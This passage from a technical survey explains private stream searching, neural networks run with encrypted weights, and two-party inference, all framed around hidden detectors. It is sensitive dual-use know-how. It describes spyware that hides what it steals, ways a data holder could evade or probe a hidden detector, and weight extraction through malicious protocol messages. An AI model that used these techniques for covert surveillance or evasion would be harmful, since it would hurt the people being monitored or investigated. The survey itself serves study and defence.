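Besides the dictionary and the type of search, the holder knows the size of the buffer, which shows roughly how many matches the owner expects. The holder also sees all the data the program reads. A search of shipping records with a dictionary of ship names clearly concerns ships, even if the holder can't tell which ones.

The dictionary is the most awkward of these. Bethencourt, Song and Waters (2006), in *New Techniques for Private Stream Searching*, point out that many useful search terms are obscure, such as the names of particular people, and that putting them in a public dictionary would reveal too much. They replace the dictionary with a hash function that assigns every possible word to one of a fixed number of entries, so the holder can no longer rule out any word. The owner encrypts a 1 in each entry that a keyword is assigned to and a 0 in all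 the others.

Hashing can cause false matches, because unrelated words can share an entry with a keyword. With about a million entries and one keyword, a document with 1,000 different words has roughly a one in a thousand chance of matching by accident. Hashing also lets the program search for two-word phrases if it treats each pair of neighbouring words as an additional word.

Someone could sabotage the search without knowing its keywords. A document that contains every word in the dictionary matches any set of keywords, so anyone who can add documents to the stream could fill the buffer with these.

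### A smaller buffer

Ostrovsky and Skeith's buffer is large because it has to keep documents from colliding. Bethencourt and colleagues let documents collide and separate them afterwards by solving equations. For each document, their program uses a pseudo-random function to pick about half the places in the buffer, then adds the document to each of them. The owner can run the same function to find out where each document went.

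Suppose the documents represented by 12 and 9 both went into one place, but only the first went into another. The owner decrypts (3, 33) from the shared place and (2, 24) from the other. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (1, 9), the pair for the second document. Dividing as before, 24 by 2 and 9 by 1, recovers 12 and 9. With more documents, the owner solves a larger set of linear equations in the same way.

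The owner first needs to know which documents matched, since otherwise every document in the stream would be another unknown. The program keeps a separate encrypted table for this. For each document, it adds c to a few places in the table, which are determined by the document's number in the stream. After decrypting the table, the owner checks each number, and a 0 in any of its places means that the document didn't match. A few non-matching documents can pass this check, but solving the equations shows that their c is 0.

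In a typical case, the new scheme needed 1.2 times as much storage as the matching documents themselves, while the original needed up to 24 times as much. Paillier encryption doubles both figures. The new scheme still had a more than 99% chance of recovering every matching document. In *New Constructions and Practical Applications for Private Stream Searching* (2006), the three researchers also tested it on a private version of Google News Alerts, a service that emails people when news articles match their search terms.

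Ostrovsky and Skeith object that the owner's work now grows with the length of the stream, because the owner has to check every document's number. This may still be worthwhile for an owner with a powerful computer and a slow connection to the holder's machine.

### Searches that need more than "or"

The basic program finds documents that contain any of the keywords. With a list twice as long, it can also match documents that lack a given word. Requiring a document to contain two words is harder. The owner could discard every document with c = 1 after decrypting the buffer, but those documents would already have taken up space and, if one of the words is common, could crowd out the real matches.

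A proper "and" search needs a number that is 0 unless both words are present. The program could compute an encrypted count for each word and multiply the two, but Paillier encryption can't multiply two encrypted numbers. Ostrovsky and Skeith therefore use an encryption scheme by Boneh, Goh and Nissim that allows one such multiplication, which lets the program find documents that contain at least one word from each of two secret sets. They later proved that with this approach, if the encryption allows products of at most t encrypted numbers, the program can require at most t words together, unless the encrypted list grows faster than in proportion to the dictionary.

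*Private Searching for Single and Conjunctive Keywords on Streaming Data* (Yi and Bertino, 2011) shows why separate sets of first and last names aren't enough for checking airline passengers against a secret list of suspects. If the suspects are Ann Baker and Carl Dixon, the program can look for a first name from {Ann, Carl} and a last name from {Baker, Dixon}. But it would also pick out Ann Dixon, who isn't on the list. Giving every full name its own dictionary entry would avoid this, but 10,000 possible names would make 100 million pairs.

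Yi and Bertino instead use a separate encrypted list for each suspect, with 1s for that person's two names. The program multiplies hidden numbers only within the same list, so the pair Ann and Dixon no longer matches. Each suspect adds 10,000 entries, and the holder can learn the number of suspects by counting the lists, unless the owner adds dummy lists.

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the limit on multiplication. If x and y are hidden numbers that are each 0 or 1, then xy means "x and y", and 1 − x means "not x". Any logical rule is a combination of these, so in principle any rule with a fixed number of steps, including a neural network, can become a hidden search. *Private Searching on Streaming Data Based on Keyword Frequency* (2014) uses this to search for documents in which a keyword appears more or less often than a secret threshold. This can help separate a document about ferries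 from one that only mentions a ferry.

The extra multiplications are slow, but the program needs them mainly to decide whether a document matches. In *Compressed Oblivious Encoding for Homomorphically Encrypted Search*, Choi, Dachman-Soled and colleagues (2021) study searches in which both the query and the data are encrypted. Earlier systems of this kind returned one match at a time and repeated the whole search for the next. Choi and colleagues pack all the matches into one short encrypted result, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. For 16 matching records, this made fetching the results 1,800 times faster and the full search 26 times faster. Like the original buffer, their method needs an upper limit on the number of matches.

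### Hidden searches in working software

The US National Security Agency developed a program of this kind called Pirk and released it as open source. The Apache Software Foundation's *Pirk Proposal* stated that Pirk was already in operational use but did not name the users. The project has since shut down, according to *Mirror of Apache Pirk (Incubating)*, the foundation's archive of its code.

Pirk searches records that each have one searchable label, such as a domain name. It avoids collisions without making extra copies by giving each search term its own range of digits. Suppose one term's entry contains an encrypted 1 and another's contains an encrypted 100. If their records are 12 and 34, the sum is 12 × 1 + 34 × 100 = 3412, and the owner can decrypt it and read both records. The holder's machine also counts how often each hashed label has appeared and puts repeated records in successive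 places. It does this for every label, so the counts don't reveal which labels the owner wants.

The holder of a Pirk query still learns a good deal about it. According to the Apache Software Foundation's manual, both sides must have a file naming the field to search and the fields to return. The holder might therefore know that the query looks up domain names, but not which ones. According to the foundation's mathematical guide, the public settings also limit the number of search terms, since the encryption must have room for every term's digits. With a 3,072-bit key and 8 bits per term, for example, there must be fewer than 384 terms. The owner can make this limit less informative by choosing a larger key than necessary, but this slows the search.

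Speed was the main problem with the Paillier versions. *WIDESEAS* (Dams, Lataille and colleagues, 2019) replaced Paillier with a fully homomorphic scheme in EncryptedQuery, another open-source program for private searches. The new version was at least a hundred times faster. Using a single thread on a laptop, it searched a terabyte of data for one term in about half a day. The query was 64 megabytes and the response was 4 megabytes. That is practical for occasional searches of stored data, but one thread, at about 24 megabytes per second, couldn't keep up with a busy network router.

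### The warning about spyware

In the intelligence example, the owner is a government agency and the holder may be an enemy. The roles can also be reversed, with an attacker as the owner and the victim as the holder. In *Analysis-Resistant Malware* (2008), Bethencourt, Song and Waters warned that spyware could use the same cryptography to hide what it was stealing. Investigators who found the spyware could read all of its code without learning which documents it was looking for.

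The three researchers tested this with a working private search program and about 200,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which US regulators had made public. They considered searching both one person's email and all the mail passing through a company's server. Both were feasible on an ordinary computer of the time. The program sent out more data than an open search for the same word, but far less than a copy of all the mail.

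Another concern was that hiding the search terms would weaken deterrence by making spying less risky. A search for particular names or projects can point to whoever wanted the information, and investigators lose that clue if the terms are hidden. In an earlier industrial espionage case in Israel, investigators linked spyware to several large companies, and the scandal led to arrests and stock losses.

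Bethencourt and colleagues saw little that could directly prevent this use. They first recommended that investigators assume the spyware could have taken anything derivable from the data it read. The encryption doesn't hide which data the spyware read or any changes it made to the machine, so investigators can still see both. They also suggested monitoring computers for unusual activity, since calculating with encrypted data takes a lot of processing. This should work best on servers, whose workload is more predictable than a personal computer's. Monitoring becomes less reliable as the encryption gets faster, and detecting the spyware doesn't reveal its search terms.

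## How can a neural network run with its weights encrypted?

What a neural network detects depends on its weights, not on a list of keywords. In encrypted-weight inference, the owner hides this by encrypting the weights before sending the network to the data holder. The holder runs the network on readable data and gets an encrypted answer.

In most research on homomorphic encryption and neural networks, the user encrypts the data, a company runs its unencrypted network on the data, and the user decrypts the answer. This can keep a medical scan secret from the company, but it doesn't hide the network from the machine that runs it. Most published speeds for "encrypted inference" were therefore measured on networks with unencrypted weights.

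### Four ways to divide the work

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares four arrangements using the example of a small hospital that wants to classify its patients' cancers with a large company's network. Privacy law may prevent the hospital from sending out patient data, and the company doesn't want to give its network away.

| Arrangement | Who runs the network | Who can read the data | Who can read the weights | Who can read the answer |
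|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | company | hospital and company | company | both |
| Trusted third party | third party | hospital and third party | company and third party | third party and hospital |
| Encrypted data | company | hospital | company | hospital |
| Encrypted weights | hospital | hospital | company | company |

When the hospital encrypts its data, the company has to do all the slow computation on ciphertexts, although the hospital gets most of the benefit. Encrypting the weights moves that work to the hospital. It is also the only one of the four approaches that suits a detector running on the machine of someone the detector's owner doesn't trust.

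In the hospital example, the company decrypts the answer and sends it back. The owner of a hidden detector would have to keep the answer secret, because returning it would give the holder oracle access to the detector. The holder can still see the network's structure.

According to Ren and colleagues, Bost and colleagues were the first to study protecting a model this way, in 2014, and fewer researchers have since worked on it than on protecting the data.

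### One neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and adds a fixed number called the bias. An activation function turns this sum into the neuron's output. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, −1 and 3 and the bias −4. For the input (1, 0, 1), its score is

2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 1 − 4 = 1.

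We can encrypt this neuron with the toy Paillier public key from the first section, which is 15. That key only encrypts numbers from 0 to 14, so we write −1 as 14 and −4 as 11, and read any result above 7 as negative. With suitable random factors, the three encrypted weights are 158, 23 and 154, and the encrypted bias is 13.

The holder raises each weight's ciphertext to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results together with the encrypted bias:

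158¹ × 23⁰ × 154¹ × 13 = 316,316,

which leaves 191 after division by 225. The owner decrypts 191 and gets 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), the same steps give 29, which decrypts to 13 and so stands for −2. The neuron fires on the first input but not on the second. The holder sees only 191 and 29 and can't tell which of them is positive.

The holder only needs to add encrypted values here because it knows the inputs. A layer of a thousand neurons repeats this calculation a thousand times. Real weights are usually fractions, so the owner multiplies them by, say, 1,000 and rounds the results before encrypting.

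### Detectors with a single layer

In *Safe crime detection*, Trask (2017) proposed surveillance with encrypted networks that look for signs of crime. The authorities would not need to collect and read everybody's data, and only criminals would lose their privacy. Trask built a prototype using a spam-detection dataset.

Bowditch and colleagues designed a more detailed version of this idea, a classifier for pro-ISIS messages. They trained it on 37,000 messages containing 44,000 different words, and each word has its own encrypted weight. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, the weights take up about 23 megabytes, which is small enough for a phone. Having several words share a weight shortens the list of weights but makes the classifier less accurate.

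If the probability the owner calculates after decrypting exceeds a threshold, the government in the scenario can use it as grounds for a warrant to read the person's messages. Bowditch and colleagues acknowledge that the owner could add a hidden function that copies the message into the encrypted answer, but they simply assume that their government doesn't want to.

A single layer can't recognise much. For example, no choice of weights would let this classifier flag only the messages that contain exactly one of two given words. Recognising objects in photographs takes many layers, and under encryption every layer after the first takes much more computation than the first.

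### Why the second layer is harder

After the first layer, the holder has encrypted scores instead of readable data. The second layer has to multiply these scores by its own encrypted weights, which Paillier encryption can't do. Fully homomorphic encryption can, but only a limited number of times before the ciphertext needs refreshing.

Most current systems for neural networks use CKKS, a fully homomorphic scheme based on Ring-LWE, a faster and more structured variant of LWE. CKKS stores each number multiplied by a large scaling factor, so that the encryption's small errors affect only the last digits. With a factor of 1,000, the number 2 might be stored as 2,001 and the number 3 as 2,999. Their product, 6,000,999, contains the scaling factor twice, so the holder divides it by 1,000 and gets about 6,001, which stands for 6.001. The holder does both the multiplication and the division on the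 encrypted numbers.

Dividing by 1,000 also divides the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Three multiplications in a row reduce a modulus of 10¹⁵ to 10¹², then 10⁹, then 10⁶. A fourth product as large as 6,000,999 would no longer fit. Each multiplication uses up one "level."

The limit applies only to successive multiplications, where each uses the result of the one before. Computing a × b × c × d takes two levels, because the holder can work out a × b and c × d separately and then multiply the results. The number of levels a calculation needs is its multiplicative depth. A network's depth grows with every layer, because each layer uses the previous one's output.

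Other fully homomorphic schemes have a similar limit. Bowditch and colleagues also tried one by Fan and Vercauteren, in which each ciphertext has a "noise budget" of roughly

log₂(modulus ÷ number of possible messages).

The toy LWE scheme in the section on private information retrieval had a modulus of 64 and four possible messages, so its budget would be log₂(16) = 4 bits. Every operation uses up some of the budget, and multiplying two ciphertexts uses up far more than adding them.

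A larger modulus allows more multiplications but weakens the encryption unless the ciphertexts also get longer. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) describes a system that converts ordinary networks into homomorphic programs. It gives typical moduli of hundreds to thousands of bits. With moduli this large, ciphertexts range from kilobytes to megabytes.

### Bootstrapping

Craig Gentry got around this limit in 2009 with the first credible design for fully homomorphic encryption. His method, bootstrapping, refreshes a ciphertext without revealing its contents. The owner encrypts the secret key and gives the encrypted key to the holder, who uses it to run the decryption steps on the used-up ciphertext. Because every step happens under encryption, the result is a fresh encryption of the number rather than the readable number itself.

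In Gentry's scheme, bootstrapping removes the errors a ciphertext has accumulated but adds some of its own. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores the ciphertext's levels but makes the stored number slightly less accurate.

Bootstrapping is slow, and it uses up levels because decryption is a calculation. Ebel and colleagues say it usually uses 13 to 15 levels. They chose settings that leave 10 levels for the network after each bootstrap. Their version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, bootstraps 351 times to process one image.

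Shifting numbers within ciphertexts takes much of the remaining time. A CKKS ciphertext holds a list of thousands of numbers, and each operation applies to the whole list at once. For the neuron above, the holder multiplies (2, −1, 3) by (1, 0, 1) position by position and gets (2, 0, 3). To add these numbers up, it shifts the list by one place to get (0, 3, 2) and by two places to get (3, 2, 0), then adds the three lists. Every position now contains 5, and adding the bias gives 1. Each shift needs a slow extra step so that the owner's key can still decrypt the result, and ResNet-50 needs about 143,000 shifts per picture.

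### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Adding and multiplying can only produce polynomials, and ReLU isn't one. The holder can't check whether an encrypted score is negative either, so the owner has to replace ReLU with a polynomial that behaves similarly. A simple choice is

x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16.

For any x between −1 and 1, this approximation differs from ReLU by at most 1/16. Outside that range, the error grows quickly. At x = −10, the approximation gives about 45, while ReLU gives 0.

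More accurate polynomials contain higher powers of x and so need more levels. Ebel and colleagues approximate ReLU with three polynomials applied one after another, which takes 14 levels. SiLU, a smoother function with a similar shape, takes 7. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, switching from ReLU to SiLU cut the time per picture from 618 seconds to 301. The switch also lowered the unencrypted network's accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%. For very small networks, Ebel and colleagues square the score instead.

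The range is a particular problem for language models, in which a few internal values are much larger than the rest. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a bound on the highest power needed, and this bound grows in proportion to the width of the range. They use two methods from earlier work to keep the range small. One puts a fixed piece of text before the user's text, because the extreme values tend to occur at the start. The other mixes the network's internal values so that none is very large. The owner can build this mixing into the weights beforehand, so it adds nothing to the encrypted calculation.

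Even so, a range measured on sample texts may not cover every input. A holder might exploit this against a hidden detector by sending it strange inputs that push its internal values out of range. The holder couldn't see whether this had worked, but the owner might get a meaningless score.

### Encrypting only the last layer

Some detectors need only their last layers encrypted. Many image classifiers are made by transfer learning, in which the developer takes a public network trained on a large collection of pictures, freezes its weights, and replaces the output layer with one or two new layers trained on a much smaller collection. Only the new layers depend on what the detector is looking for.

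Maciazek and Allison (2025) showed in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* that leaving these layers unencrypted can give the criterion away. In one experiment, they attacked classifiers that each recognised one person's face. Each classifier had been trained on one picture of that person and nine pictures of other people. The attacker knew the classifier's structure, how it was trained and what kind of pictures it was trained on, but not whose face it recognised.

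Maciazek and Allison trained 2.56 million similar classifiers on pictures they knew. They then trained another network to take a classifier's new weights and produce a picture of the person it recognised. In 44% of cases, the result closely matched the real training picture. Only 0.3% of results matched by coincidence. If a detector looks for one person, such a picture reveals what it is looking for.

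Adding random noise during training can prevent this, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. In similar experiments with handwritten digits and photographs of objects, enough noise to stop the attack lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points when the training set had 10 pictures, and by slightly over 10 points when it had 40.

In a later version of the paper, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*, Maciazek and Allison propose encrypting the new weights instead. The encryption is "reverse" because the input stays readable. The holder runs the public layers as usual, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The encrypted layer then computes weighted sums of these numbers. Because the numbers are not encrypted, this needs only addition, as in the single-neuron example.

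The encrypted part can be very small. EfficientNet-B0, one of the networks tested, normally produces 1,280 features, so a new output layer with ten neurons has 12,800 weights and ten biases. Encrypted with a 2,048-bit Paillier key, these would take less than 7 megabytes. The face classifiers have two new layers, with four neurons feeding into one. The holder could compute the four encrypted scores using only addition and send them to the owner, who would decrypt them and finish the computation.

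This leaves the public layers and all the features unencrypted. A holder couldn't tell which features count towards a detection, but might not need to know that to evade the detector. It could use the gradients of the public layers to adjust a picture until its features resembled those of a harmless one. The encrypted layer would then give both pictures similar scores, whatever it was trained to detect.

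### Encrypting a few early neurons

With PrivDNN, a system Ren and colleagues designed for image networks, the owner instead encrypts some of the filters in the first two layers and leaves all the other weights readable. The early layers of an image network consist of these filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture.

The owner adds filters to the encrypted set one at a time, each time picking the one that best keeps the network accurate for authorised users while making it inaccurate for anyone who can't use the encrypted part.

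The holder runs the readable filters normally and the encrypted ones under homomorphic encryption. The later layers need readable numbers, so the holder sends the encrypted results to the owner for decryption, first multiplying them by a random number to stop the owner from working out what was in the picture. The owner returns the decrypted values, and the holder divides them by the random number and runs the rest of the network unencrypted. Ren and colleagues tried two known methods of reconstructing the pictures from the decrypted values, and neither produced anything recognisable.

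Decrypting partway through keeps the encrypted part shallow, so it needs few multiplications in a row. Ren and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they encrypted one of the six filters in the first layer and four of the 16 in the second, a desktop computer processed 5,000 images in 190 seconds. With the whole network encrypted, processing took 5,647 seconds, about 30 times as long.

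PrivDNN reduced memory use even more. In the fully encrypted version, the 30,720 weights of one later layer took up 151 gigabytes, or about 5 megabytes each, compared with 4 bytes each in an ordinary network. PrivDNN needed between 2.5 and 5 gigabytes in total, depending on the number of encrypted filters.

This protection is weaker than full encryption. Someone who left out the five encrypted filters could still read about 81% of the digits correctly. They can also try to replace the missing weights by retraining the network on some labelled pictures. Ren and colleagues tested this on VGG16, a larger network that sorts photographs into ten categories with 90% accuracy.

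| Filters encrypted in the first two layers | Accuracy without them | Accuracy after retraining on 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 84% |
| 75% | 25% | 58% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% |

A network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 pictures reached 50%. Encrypting half the filters therefore left the holder much better off than starting again, but encrypting all of them made the remaining weights useless for this attack.

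Sending decrypted values back to the holder is also risky. If the owner did this for the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3, the input (0, 0, 0) would give the bias, −4. The input (1, 0, 0) would give −2, so the first weight must be 2, and two more inputs would reveal the others. PrivDNN is harder to attack this way because the owner decrypts only after two layers, with a squaring step between them. But the recovery tests relied on retraining, so they don't show how well PrivDNN would resist a holder who chose inputs to solve for the weights.

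A dishonest holder could also send the encrypted weights to the owner and ask the owner to decrypt them. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues add a small layer that the owner applies after decrypting. The owner keeps this layer's weights secret, so the holder gets back only a scrambled version of whatever it sent.

PrivDNN was designed to stop people copying a network and is poorly suited to hiding a criterion. The holder sees the final answer for every picture, so it has oracle access for as long as the owner keeps decrypting. The holder can also read the later layers, which usually respond to whole objects rather than edges and textures, and could study them with the methods that work on any unencrypted network.

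### What it costs to run a whole network

Most of the large networks that researchers have run under fully homomorphic encryption had readable weights and encrypted data.

| Network | Weights encrypted? | Data encrypted? | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (Ren and colleagues) | all | no | desktop computer | 5,647 seconds for 5,000 images |
| LeNet-5 with PrivDNN (Ren and colleagues) | 5 of 22 filters | no | desktop computer | 190 seconds for 5,000 images |
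| ResNet-50 (Ebel and colleagues) | no | yes | one processor thread | 9 hours for one image |
| YOLO-v1 (Ebel and colleagues) | no | yes | one processor thread | 17.5 hours for one image |
| Llama-3-8B (Fan and colleagues) | no | yes | one H100 graphics processor | 366 seconds for 128 tokens |

YOLO-v1 is the closest of these to a practical detector. It finds 20 kinds of objects in a photograph and marks where they are. The version Ebel and colleagues used has 139 million weights, and they call its speed "still far from practical". More threads or a graphics processor would shorten the 17.5 hours considerably.

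Llama-3-8B is a language model with about 8 billion weights. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 of its layers on an encrypted text of 128 tokens in just over six minutes. With an earlier method of arranging the numbers in the ciphertexts, the run took 27 minutes on the same hardware. Their system protects only the user's text, and they explicitly treat the weights as public.

Matrix multiplication can take longer than bootstrapping. In *MOAI* (2026), which also runs Llama-3-8B with unencrypted weights, the three largest matrix multiplications in each layer took about 18 seconds of GPU time for a single token, while three bootstrapping operations took about 3.4 seconds. *TurboFHE* (2026) speeds up this kind of work by automatically dividing it among several GPUs.

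Encrypting the weights of such a network would make it even slower. Multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight takes relatively little computation, but multiplying two encrypted numbers requires an additional step like the one for shifting a list. The holder would have to do this for billions of weights in Llama-3-8B.

Storage would be a problem too. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under homomorphic encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext and uses a 1,763-bit modulus. A full-size ciphertext with these settings takes about 29 megabytes, or nearly 900 bytes per number. At that rate, the encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B would fill about 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted at two bytes per weight. The owner could reduce this by using a smaller modulus for weights that need fewer levels, but the H100 in Fan and colleagues' test has only 80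 gigabytes of memory.

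## What is hidden when owner and user compute the answer together, and is the network's structure hidden too?

In two-party inference, the network stays on the owner's server, whereas encrypted-weight inference puts it on the user's machine. The data stay with the user, and the owner and user exchange messages until one of them has the answer. This hides the data from the owner and the weights from the user. Because they keep communicating, they can use a different cryptographic method for each kind of step instead of running the whole network under fully homomorphic encryption.

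### One layer, split into shares

Most of these protocols use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. For example, modulo 16, the number 1 can be split into 10 and 7, because their sum, 17, leaves a remainder of 1. Someone who has only one share learns nothing about the number.

Take the neuron from the previous section, with the weights 2, −1 and 3 and the bias −4. The user has the input (1, 0, 1), encrypts each number with their own key, and sends the ciphertexts to the owner. The owner can read the weights, so it only has to multiply encrypted numbers by known ones:

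2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 1 = 5.

If the owner returned this encrypted 5, the user would learn something about the weights, so the owner first subtracts a random number, say 11, under encryption. The user decrypts the result and gets 5 − 11 = −6, which is 10 modulo 16. The owner adds the bias to its random number and keeps 11 − 4 = 7. The shares 10 and 7 add up to 17, which is 1 modulo 16. This is the neuron's score, and neither side has seen it. With any other weights, the user would have been just as likely to get 10.

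Later layers work on shares. If the next layer multiplies this score by a weight of 3, the owner multiplies its share and gets 21, or 5 modulo 16. The owner and user multiply the user's share through another encrypted exchange, which gives 30, or 14 modulo 16. The sum of 5 and 14 is 19, or 3 modulo 16, the right answer. In practice, they split the 14 into shares as well.

The returned ciphertext can still leak information about the owner's weights. In encryption based on learning with errors, the ciphertext's error grows with the weights the owner multiplies by, and the user has the key needed to read that error. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a two-party system for language models and other transformers, prevents this leak by hiding the error before the user decrypts, for instance by adding much larger random noise.

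### A garbled circuit for one comparison

To apply ReLU, the two sides have to find out whether a score is negative, which neither can tell from its own share. They can do this with a garbled circuit, a method Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. One party encodes a circuit of logic gates, and the other runs it without being able to read the values inside.

Suppose the user has a number from 0 to 3, written as two bits, and the detector fires if the number reaches a secret threshold. If the threshold is 3, both bits have to be 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If the threshold is 1, either bit is enough, so it is an OR gate.

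| User's number | High bit | Low bit | Output if the threshold is 3 | Output if the threshold is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The owner picks two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. Say these are 58 and 13 for the high bit, 71 and 24 for the low bit, and 36 and 90 for the output. For each row of the table, the owner encrypts the correct output label, using that row's two input labels together as the key. The owner then shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the user.

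The user needs the labels for their own two bits but doesn't want to tell the owner what the bits are. As in symmetric PIR, oblivious transfer lets the user fetch the labels privately. A user with the number 2 gets the labels 13 and 71. These decrypt only one of the four ciphertexts, which contains 36 if the threshold is 3 and 90 if the threshold is 1. The user sees one random number and can't tell what it stands for, or whether the gate was an AND or an OR.

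The two sides can decide who gets the answer. The owner learns whether the detector fired if the user sends back the output label, and the user learns this if the owner reveals which output label stands for 1. The owner has to garble the circuit again for each input, because a user who collected both labels for a wire could open several rows and compare them.

Larger numbers need a chain of gates. *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions* (Sadeghi and Schneider, 2009) describes a design with one gate per bit, in which the threshold's bits determine which gates are ANDs and which are ORs. Inside a neural network, the circuit must also add the two shares at the start and split the result into new shares at the end.

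### From small networks to language models

Schneider's *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party Computation* traces this research to a 2006 paper by Barni, Orlandi and Piva. CryptoNets (2016) drew much more attention to the problem. It used only homomorphic encryption, encrypting the user's data but leaving the owner's weights unencrypted. Gazelle (2018) kept homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums but used garbled circuits for the activation functions. Delphi (2020) moved most of the slow encryption work to a stage before the user's input arrives. Cheetah (2022) made the weighted sums more efficient and replaced the garbled circuits with faster comparisons based on oblivious transfer.

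Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025), in *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, ran the same tiny two-layer network with each technique. The unprotected network took 0.24 milliseconds. The garbled version was about 161 times slower, and the homomorphic version was more than 20,000 times slower, partly because it used only three of the 8,192 slots in each ciphertext. The garbled version needed about 11 megabytes of memory on each side, while the homomorphic server needed about a gigabyte. Both parties ran on one machine, so the test left out communication delays, which matter more for a protocol that sends many messages.

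Being able to compare numbers also solves the range problem that polynomial activation functions have under fully homomorphic encryption. Lu and colleagues use polynomials for SiLU only between −8 and 4. Their protocol outputs almost exactly 0 below that range and almost exactly the input above it, so extreme inputs don't cause large errors.

The main drawback is the amount of data the owner and user must exchange. For BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, BumbleBee exchanges 6.4 gigabytes to process a text of 128 tokens. Iron, a system from 2022, needed 76.5 gigabytes. A phone that used BumbleBee to check 100 such messages a day would still send and receive 640 gigabytes daily. With LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, BumbleBee takes about eight minutes on ordinary processors to generate one token.

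Graphics processors and advance preparation make joint computation much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system that runs BERT-large, a network with 24 layers, on 128 tokens in about three seconds, with 2.4 gigabytes of communication. But the system needs a high-end graphics processor on each side and about 37 gigabytes of keys, prepared in advance for each input. Homomorphic encryption without back-and-forth can now run large language models too. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a graphics processor for models up to Llama-3-8B.

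It is hard to say which approach is ahead. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems that hide the user's data, the weights or both. Only one of the 1,891 pairs could be compared directly, because the systems in every other pair differed in what they protected, whom they trusted, or which resources they counted. The largest model any system had run with standard protection had 13 billion weights, while commercial models have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion weights would take minutes to hours per token and that its one-time setup would require terabytes of communication.

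A detector doesn't have to be that large, and it usually needs one pass through the network instead of one for every generated word. Two-party inference is therefore feasible for occasional checks with a small or medium-sized network. Continuous monitoring of a phone would still use far too much data.

### What someone gets by taking the user's software

Someone who copies the program from the user's phone gets the protocol's code, a description of the network's layers and the user's own keys, but not the weights, even in encrypted form. If the program also contains login details that the owner's server accepts, they can connect to the detector and submit any data they like. If the protocol gives its answer to the user, this amounts to oracle access.

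The owner can close the account or limit how often each user may connect, which isn't possible once someone has copied a readable network. Sadeghi and Schneider recommend such a limit because every answer reveals a little about the network. Schneider sees no need for these protocols with very simple models, such as support vector machines, because users can easily steal them anyway.

The drawback is that the detector works only when the phone is online. A user can avoid it by cutting the connection, although the owner would notice that the requests had stopped.

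### Parties who follow the rules and parties who don't

Most of these guarantees assume that both parties are honest-but-curious (also called semi-honest), meaning that they follow every step of the protocol but study all the messages they receive to learn whatever they can. A malicious party may do anything, such as send false values, skip steps or stop halfway. Lu and colleagues protect only against honest-but-curious parties, as do most of the systems Das and colleagues reviewed.

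This assumption is reasonable for a hospital and a software company under contract, but much less reasonable for a detector that monitors people who want to evade it. With some protocols, a user who sends false messages can even extract the weights.

In Blind Seer, a system for private database searches, clients submitted each secret query twice, once to the search and once to a separate check that the query was allowed. According to Fisch, Vo and colleagues, in *Malicious-Client Security in Blind Seer*, a dishonest client could submit a permitted query to the check and a forbidden one to the search undetected. They fixed this by giving the client only one set of garbled-circuit labels for the query, which the search and the check both use.

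That repair added almost no overhead, but it depends on the particular system and protects only against a dishonest client. General protection takes much more computation. In one method, cut-and-choose, the party that garbles the circuit makes many copies, and the other party opens a random selection to check that they are correct. Fisch and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 128 times the original work if the chance of successful cheating is to be as low as 1 in 2¹²⁸. Newer techniques reduce this, but at the time they still made the computation at least ten times slower.

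The owner can cheat too. In the threshold example, it could replace the AND gate with one that outputs the user's high bit. The four ciphertexts would look the same, and the user would send back a piece of their own data instead of the detector's answer. Protection against malicious parties can force the owner to use the agreed circuit, but if the threshold or the weights are secret inputs, the user still can't tell whether they belong to the detector the owner described.

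None of these protocols can make the user supply the right data, either. A user can run the protocol perfectly on a harmless picture while keeping the real one elsewhere, and the cryptography can't prevent this.

### Private data without a private network

In some systems, owner and user compute the answer together, but only the data is protected. Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, ran DNAGPT, a network that classifies DNA sequences, on encrypted DNA. The server computes the weighted sums on the encrypted data. For operations that homomorphic encryption handles badly, such as activation functions, the server sends the encrypted values to the user, who decrypts them, does the calculation and encrypts the results.

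This avoids bootstrapping and polynomial approximations. Processing one input of 103 tokens took 6,683 seconds on one graphics processor and required the user's side to decrypt or encrypt values more than 10,000 times. The final label was correct.

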